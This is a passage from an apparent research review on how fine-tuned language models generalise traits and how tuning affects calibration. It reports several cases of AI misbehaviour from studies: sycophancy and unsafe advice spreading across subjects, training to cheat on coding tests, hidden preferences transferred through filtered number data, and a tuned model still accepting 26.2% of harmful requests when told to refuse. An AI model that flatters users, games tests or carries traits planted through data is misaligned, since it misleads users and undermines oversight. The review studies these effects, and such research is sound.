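Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how trained behavior spreads to new subjects in five open models. They trained the models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy. After a probit transformation, which expresses rates in standard deviations, the rate of the behavior on the new subject rose almost linearly with its rate on the training subject. The models mostly shared one line for each pair of subjects, whatever the learning rate or length of training. A line fitted without one of the models predicted that model's sycophancy well (median R² of 0.94) and its unsafe advice less well (0.67).

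A single inferred character could produce such a line, since its weight would determine behaviour on every subject. But the slope for unsafe advice depended on which layers of the network were trained. From medicine to home repairs, it was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. If the unsafe rate on home repairs started at 10% and the rate on medicine rose by one standard deviation, the rate on home repairs would rise to 26% at the first slope and 18% at the second.

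Bayes' rule has no term for which layers a developer updates. If the examples alone determined the inferred author, two networks that had learned them equally well should also behave alike on other inputs, even if different layers had been updated. The choice of layers made no clear difference to sycophancy, which spread to new subjects almost completely in both cases.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a behaviour stays tied to the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. They trained two open models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests, under 15 system prompts. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, but under some other prompts it stayed tied to the prompt. The further a prompt had moved the model's internal state from its default before training,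 the less the behaviour learned under it spread. This correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

They also changed this distance directly, by training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When they then trained the model to be sycophantic under the playful prompt, the sycophancy spread more widely to other prompts. The rate under the training prompt was 5.6 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts, compared with 26 points before this change.

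The inferred-author prediction can explain why behaviour learned under a distinctive prompt stays confined to that prompt, since the behaviour is evidence only about that character. It explains less well why a change to the default character affects others. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests with no system prompt. When they instructed it to refuse them, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none. They also recount a case at OpenAI in which rewards for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona led a chatbot to mention goblins under other personas. The nerdy prompt already explained the metaphors, so a model that only inferred an author would probably not have used them elsewhere.

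### Preferences passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model acquires a trait from training texts that have no visible connection with it. In the main experiment, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues describe it in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a "teacher" model is told in its system prompt that it loves owls and then continues sequences of numbers. A filter removes anything that refers to owls, and a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the prompt, is fine-tuned on what remains. The student then develops a preference for owls. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues filtered out 23–38% of the number data for formatting and also found the effect with code and reasoning text.

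The author of these numbers is the same model with a prompt about owls. No human author fits them, because people who love owls don't choose recognisably different numbers. Suppose the prompt changes the distribution of each number by only 0.01 nats, and the student sees 10,000 sequences of ten numbers. Together, the sequences contain about 1,000 nats of evidence for the prompt, far more than enough to identify it among any plausible set of alternatives. An ideal predictor whose hypotheses included prompted copies of itself would therefore assign almost all its probability to an author that loves owls.

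Blank and colleagues' results partly support this reading. They found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost eliminated the transfer. However, students also learned random vectors that corresponded to no recognisable trait. So ordinary imitation of a slightly altered network can account for the learning, and the preference appears when the alteration happens to correspond to a recognisable trait.

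Other studies count against the idea that the student accurately infers a character. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may acquire a different trait more strongly than the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher acts essentially as a random network when it generates the data, so similar numbers needn't come from similar preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with teachers that favour something can't show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. A student that names owls more often, for example, may only have a habit of mentioning them.

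*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a local habit. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original network fixed. The researchers used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With one LoRA setting, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. The original model's rate was 8.9%. In other runs with the Qwen prompt, switching off the added weights only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

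This result is less decisive than it looks, because a model could naturally tie a fact about a character to that character's name. The student might have learned that "ChatGPT" loves wolves and nothing about "Qwen". But when there was no system prompt, the effect could also attach to the chat-format markers, which don't describe anyone. The phrase present in training seems to matter at least as much as the speaker's identity.

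Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and Cloud and colleagues found none between models that started from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer in both cases using small base models, though it was much weaker in the second. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their pre-training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

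Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the teacher's frequencies. Training on these numbers preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. So in the Pythia models, much of the preference came from how often each number appeared, regardless of order.

### Unusual vocabulary in reasoning text

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported unusual vocabulary in the reasoning text of heavily reward-trained models. If people don't write that way, inferring a human author doesn't explain the vocabulary. Selecting texts with correct answers could still make a rare usage more common, but by a factor of at most 1/Z, where Z is the share of the base model's texts that reach the right answer. If that share is 5%, the maximum factor is 20.

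A more natural explanation for a larger increase is that reinforcement learning strengthened a habit along with successful reasoning, since a reward for correct answers doesn't penalise strange words in the reasoning. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account makes a prediction here. The text should stay readable if the network treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, but there is no such reason for it to resemble anyone's writing if the network treats it as a calculation that helps simulate the Assistant.

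### Authors who never existed

The bird-name result is unusual because the inferred author belongs to a real population. Anyone can check what nineteenth-century naturalists wrote, and how often. The malicious programmer less clearly belongs to one, since few people who plant security holes also announce plans for world domination, though fictional villains and computers do. No one wrote as a present-day AI assistant before such assistants existed. Marks and colleagues note that descriptions of earlier assistants now enter the training data and appear to influence later assistants. This population is therefore growing, but it consists partly of text that tuned models wrote.

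An author who never existed can still define a distribution if the base model gives definite probabilities to what that author would write. Saying that the fine-tuned model predicts this author is then a claim about the base model's drafts, not about people, and it can be wrong.

Some fine-tuned models may not match any single author, even an imaginary one. Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to imitate a liar. Alternatively, training might add a policy of switching between two people. The model would imitate Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, when asked about those Olympics, and Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, on every other subject. Each answer would then be a genuine prediction of what somebody would say, but no single author would give all of them.

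To test whether a tuned model has inferred an author, a researcher could put a sample of the training texts into the base model's prompt and ask it unrelated questions. Its answers would show which author it infers from the texts, before anyone has seen how the tuned model behaves. Suppose that, after 50 passages with archaic bird names, 30% of the base model's answers give the number of US states as 38. A tuned model that gave that number about 30% of the time would be behaving like the author its base model had inferred. A tuned model that used the old bird names just as often but gave the modern number of states would have learned only to use those names.

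## What the probabilities and answers of a tuned model can be taken to predict

Most people who use a tuned model see its answers, and sometimes its token probabilities, but not its base model or its filter. They want to know how likely an answer is to be true. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that users usually can't learn this from token probabilities, because people use language models for three different tasks, each with a different ideal distribution.

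### Three probabilities

Suppose a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, but writers mention heads more readily than tails, so 75% of texts that begin "The coin landed on" continue with "heads". A perfect base model therefore gives "heads" a probability of 75%. If a developer instead asks a model to guess the next toss and rewards correct guesses, the best model gives "heads" a probability of 100%. Wagner and Abend call these the completion distribution (75% heads), the response distribution (100%) and the event distribution (60%, the coin's actual chance).

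The first two can differ even when the question is only about words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a base model should give "are" a probability equal to its frequency in that position in ordinary text. If "are" is the most frequent continuation, a model asked which word is most likely to follow should answer "are" nearly every time. Wagner and Abend point out that researchers have treated a gap between these two numbers as a defect, although a perfect model would show the same gap.

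A completion probability equals the chance of an event only if writers report such events faithfully. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom bother to write that a banana is yellow. A response probability equals the chance of an event only if the model estimates that chance correctly and picks its answers at random in proportion to the estimate. Picking answers this way makes the model less accurate, as in the yes-or-no question from *UpSkill*.

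They therefore recommend that models state the probability in the answer, as in Christiano's "Probably" example. The accurate answer to "How likely is heads?" is "60%", and training purely for accuracy does not reward exaggerating that figure.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows models shifting from matching frequencies to choosing answers in a setting where the source's frequencies are known exactly. The source was a Bayesian player, who weighs prior belief against evidence by Bayes' rule, and small models learned from the puzzle games it played. Before reinforcement learning, the models changed their approach after a failure about as often as the player did. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the outcome then made them choose decisively instead of matching the player's frequencies.

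### How a filter for truth can spoil calibration

Keeping only true answers for fine-tuning can make a model's probabilities less accurate. Suppose a model faces many questions it can't tell apart, and the answer to 80% of them is "Yes". The base model says "Yes" 80% of the time, so its probability is accurate.

If the developer draws one answer per question from the base model and keeps the correct ones, they keep a "Yes" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and a "No" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. "Yes" therefore makes up 64/68, or 94.1%, of the kept answers. A model that predicts the kept answers perfectly outputs "Yes" 94.1% of the time, but "Yes" is the right answer to only 80% of the questions.

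The filter has this effect because it discards questions along with answers. It loses 80% of the questions whose answer is "No" and only 20% of those whose answer is "Yes". If the developer keeps drafting until each question has a correct answer, every question contributes exactly one answer, and "Yes" makes up 80% of the data again. This takes an average of 1.25 drafts for a "Yes" question and five for a "No" question, or two overall. If the developer gives up on a question after four drafts and keeps at most one correct answer per question, the share of "Yes" falls in between, at 87.1%.

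Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty moves the probabilities further from the base model's. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the penalty's weight β is 0.2. Because the model can't tell the questions apart, "Yes" gets 0.8 on average and "No" gets 0.2. The optimal policy multiplies the base model's 4 to 1 odds of "Yes" by exp(0.6/0.2), or about 20. This raises the odds to about 80 to 1, so the tuned model answers "Yes" 98.8% of the time.

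| Training | How often the model says "Yes" | Share of its answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 80% | 68% |
| Correct answers from one draft per question | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| Redrafting until correct | 80% | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.2 | 98.8% | 79.3% |

Accuracy rises as calibration gets worse, and neither change results from a mistake in training. An editor who applied the exponential rule to single drafts would get 94.0%, not 98.8%. The usual equivalence between filtering and reinforcement learning fails here because the reward depends on which kind of question the model is answering, which the model can't detect. If it could recognise every "No" question, it would answer all of them correctly and the filter would cause no distortion.

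Hard tasks were also underrepresented in one case of training language agents. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) adds a loss for forecasting actions to reinforcement learning and computes it only on successful episodes. Some tasks give full reward for refusing the request. Early in training, the agent succeeded at 52% of these, compared with 8.9% of the tasks that required changing a database. If both kinds of task were equally common, refusal tasks would supply 85% of the successes. The forecaster then carried refusals over to tasks that required action.

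### Selection on luck

If a model can't tell the questions apart, whether the answer is "Yes" is a matter of luck from its position, and the one-draft filter favours the lucky drafts. The damage can be much worse when an agent's results depend on chance events, as in the earlier choice between a safe step and a gamble.

Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 5 or make a bet that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 10, for an average loss of 8. If the developer keeps only transcripts with a payoff of 10, every kept transcript contains a bet, even if the agent bet only once in a hundred attempts. A model fine-tuned on them will always bet. If it also learns to predict the result, it will give winning a probability of 100%, because no kept transcript contains a loss.

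A less demanding filter would do much less harm. If the agent originally bets half the time and the developer keeps every transcript with a payoff of at least 5, all the sure payments pass but only one bet in ten does. Bets then make up 9% of the kept transcripts.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies this problem in decision transformers and similar methods, which condition on a desired result. In its simplest task, one action always earns 1, while one gamble earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. When asked for a result of 1, a perfect predictor of the data takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the model already correctly predicts what agents who earned 1 did.

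They prove that such a model can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an agent reached the goal provides no extra information about how the environment responded to its actions. A payoff of 10 does not meet this condition, because it shows that the bet won. Their remedy, ESPER, groups transcripts so that the group provides no information about chance events, then labels each transcript with its group's average result. In the example, every bet would be labeled −8, including the winning ones, and every sure payment would be labeled 5. A user who asks for 5 then gets the sure payment.

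On a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where the highest possible score is 1, ESPER scored 0.81 and the ordinary decision transformer scored 0.57. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a good model of the environment and that its training can be unstable. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) similarly conditions the agent on a learned summary of the future, and penalises any information in that summary about the environment's randomness.

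When a developer can replay a situation, averaging is simpler. If the developer repeats each choice ten times and keeps it only when the average payoff is at least 5, the bet has to win at least eight of the ten times, which happens in about one in 2.7 million sets of ten.

Luck can also affect an agent whose weights never change. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), models wrote a lesson after a run with one of two tools, then chose a tool for the next run. When choosing, they could see the lesson and a log of both tools' reliability. After the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of the next runs, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The study did not establish a similar effect when the worse tool succeeded by luck.

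Filtering outputs by their results can keep bad conduct even when chance isn't involved. *AgentLens* (2026) classified between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful coding runs, depending on the model, as "lucky", meaning that they reached a correct patch through a poor process, such as blind retries. A model trained to predict successful runs would also learn the retries.

### Calibration before and after tuning

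The best-known report of lost calibration is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). According to Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, it found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the tuned model was less so. Factors other than tuning also affected calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

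Multiple-choice questions are convenient because a single token gives the whole answer. With open questions, the probability of one answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Many tuned models were not, and these were typically overconfident.

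Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on log loss. If a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60%, lowering the probability of its most probable answers to 60% would reduce the average loss by 0.02 nats. They prove that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then argue, with only partial proofs, that pre-training finds these improvements when they are easy to learn. To make such an adjustment, the network must be able to estimate the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word.

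Written reasoning breaks this condition because the answer depends on steps the model hasn't yet produced. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the mathematics questions. On the school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. Wagner and Abend expect training for correct responses to make tuned models overconfident, but their argument doesn't explain underconfidence in base models.

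Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models descended from Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with log loss were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation. They tested only this one family of models. The theory also predicts calibration only on data like the training data, which for a model fine-tuned on filtered answers means the filtered answers. In the 80% example, a model that answers "Yes" 94.1% of the time is perfectly calibrated about the kept answers but overconfident about the truth. Log loss therefore keeps a tuned model calibrated about the truth only when the fine-tuning set contains true answers in their real proportions.

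Further training can restore much of the calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.195 for a model tuned by direct preference optimisation. Adjusting the temperature reduced the error to 0.113, and fine-tuning with calibration as an explicit aim reduced it to 0.024. Training for calibration alone brought the error close to zero, but the model then guessed at random and got 25% of its answers right. Such a model is calibrated if it is always 25% confident, even though its answers are useless.

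### Probabilities that the model states

A stated probability is also text, so the three-way distinction applies to it. When a base model outputs "70%", it is predicting the number a writer would put there. In the discussion of *Are language models good at making predictions*, a commenter pointed out that if people always rounded to the nearest 10%, base GPT-4 would too, which would limit how well calibrated its numbers could be.

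Rewarding only correct answers doesn't train a model to state its confidence accurately, so the reward must also depend on the stated confidence. Suppose the model answers "Yes" with an 80% chance of being right and states a confidence c. The developer subtracts (1 − c)² from the reward if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. The average penalty is smallest when the model states 80%, at 0.16, compared with 0.20 for stating 100% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

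This penalty alone would be a bad reward, because a model could avoid it completely by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. If a correct answer also earns 1, the honest "Yes, 80%" earns 0.64 on average and the certain mistake earns 0, so the ideal model gives "Yes, 80%" every time. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) cites several works on training models to express confidence, including *Beyond Binary Rewards*, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* and *ConfTuner*. Its own method uses the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence after training, without changing the weights.

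Without such corrections, a model's stated confidence can be too high or too low. Scale AI tested several OpenAI reasoning models on school-level word problems, and each solved about 96–97% of them. Average stated confidence was 84% for o3 and 100% for o1 and o3-mini. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found much larger errors when GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano labelled texts. Their expected calibration errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.62 on two datasets, about humour and emotional tone.

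Fitting a simple curve from stated confidence to accuracy, using labelled examples, reduced these errors to about 0.03 or less. On the humour dataset, the corrected confidences still had a Brier score (the average squared error of a probability) of about 0.23, and giving 50% for every answer would score 0.25. The corrected confidences matched accuracy on average, but they were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

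Wagner and Abend acknowledge that the probabilities current models state in their answers are often poorly calibrated. They argue that this comes from limits in the models' knowledge and reasoning, which better training can fix, whereas training for correct responses moves token probabilities away from event probabilities by design.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, uses the probabilities that a model gives to phrases. In one of his examples, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After the prompt is reworded without changing the evidence, these become 0.20 and 0.40. Both phrases describe the same state of a patient, and their combined probability stays at 0.60. A calibration step, tested on separate cases, might map this total to 0.51, and Dixon doesn't treat the uncalibrated 0.60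 as the chance that the case is urgent. In tests on financial text, probabilities derived from phrases in this way were better than the numbers that the same models printed, although the order of the evidence still affected the results.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Wagner and Abend make an exception for users who train a separate probability estimator, and Dixon's calibration step is such an estimator. A user with reference cases can turn phrase probabilities into estimates about the world, but there is no general reason to read the probabilities that way without such cases.

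### Models that don't sample what they state

If a user asks a model to toss a biased coin, the model should answer at random, giving each side with the same probability as the coin. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small tuned model. For five of six families of distributions, the model could nearly always name the family and parameters that the prompt specified. But when the prompt described a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8%.

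A tendency to choose the best guess can't explain this number, since the best guess is tails. Wagner and Abend mention evidence that language models favour heads even when told that a coin is fair, so a bias learned from text is a more likely cause. Raters who judge one answer at a time wouldn't have corrected this bias, as with text-davinci-002's random numbers.

Arabi and colleagues calculated the model's probabilities exactly for targets with few outcomes and found a median total variation distance of 0.37 from the stated distribution, so the error is present before any sampling. On families of distributions held out of training, even the best temperature for each target removed only 19% of the error. Larger untrained models did no better. Arabi and colleagues also cite two other 2026 studies that provide evidence that post-training moves samples further from the specified distribution.

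Their remedy gives each sampled outcome a reward of twice the difference between its target probability and its frequency among the other samples in the group. Suppose the target probability of heads is 0.005 and 43 of 64 tosses come up heads. Each "Heads" then receives 2 × (0.005 − 42/63) = −1.32, and each "Tails" receives 2 × (0.995 − 20/63) = 1.36. If every sample in the group received the same reward, the model would learn nothing, because this kind of reinforcement learning subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward.

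After training, the probability of "Heads" for this coin fell to 4.1%, still eight times too high. The median error on the unfamiliar families fell by 36%, with almost no drop in scores on tests of general ability. Log-loss training on the stated probabilities reduced the error nearly as much but lowered the model's score by 10 percentage points on a test of knowledge and 23 on a test of following instructions. Like *MaD-RL*, the researchers' method needs a target distribution that somebody can write down.

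### What a user can infer

For a base model that answers a short factual question directly, the probability of an answer, added up over its different wordings, is a fair first estimate of the chance that it is correct. For a tuned model, the same number shows how consistently the model gives that answer. To infer the chance of truth from it, a user has to know how the developer trained the model, as the 80% example shows when the share of "Yes" questions varies:

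| Share of questions whose answer is "Yes" | Tuned on correct single drafts | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 80.3% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

A "Yes" with a probability of 98.8% could have a 90% chance of being right from one model and an 80% chance from the other. Within each column, though, answers with higher probabilities are still more likely to be right. Token probabilities can therefore help a user decide which answers to check first, provided the questions are of a similar kind and the training has preserved this order.

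Repeated samples estimate the same response probabilities less precisely. If "Yes" is correct for 80% of questions of some kind, a user who asks the reinforcement-tuned model one of them ten times will get ten identical answers 88% of the time. Distinguishing these questions from ones where "Yes" is correct 90% of the time takes hundreds of samples, because the model answers "No" in 1.2% of samples for the first kind and 0.2% for the second. Agreement among samples also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

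When a model writes out its reasoning, the share of samples that agree on an answer can understate or overstate how likely that answer is to be correct. On the school-level mathematics problems that Nakkiran and colleagues used, both base and tuned models were underconfident when they reasoned, so the most common answer was more reliable than its share suggested. On harder problems, the tuned models were overconfident. A user who sees 60% agreement can't tell whether that figure is too low or too high without checking some of the model's answers against known correct ones.

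A stated probability is at least about the user's question, and it is often the only number a commercial model provides. Before relying on it, a user can ask the model a few hundred similar questions with known answers and check how often it is right at each level of confidence. If it was right on 150 of the 200 questions where it stated 90%, the user can treat a new "90%" on the same kind of question as about 75%. This correction may fail on other kinds of questions or after the developer updates the model.
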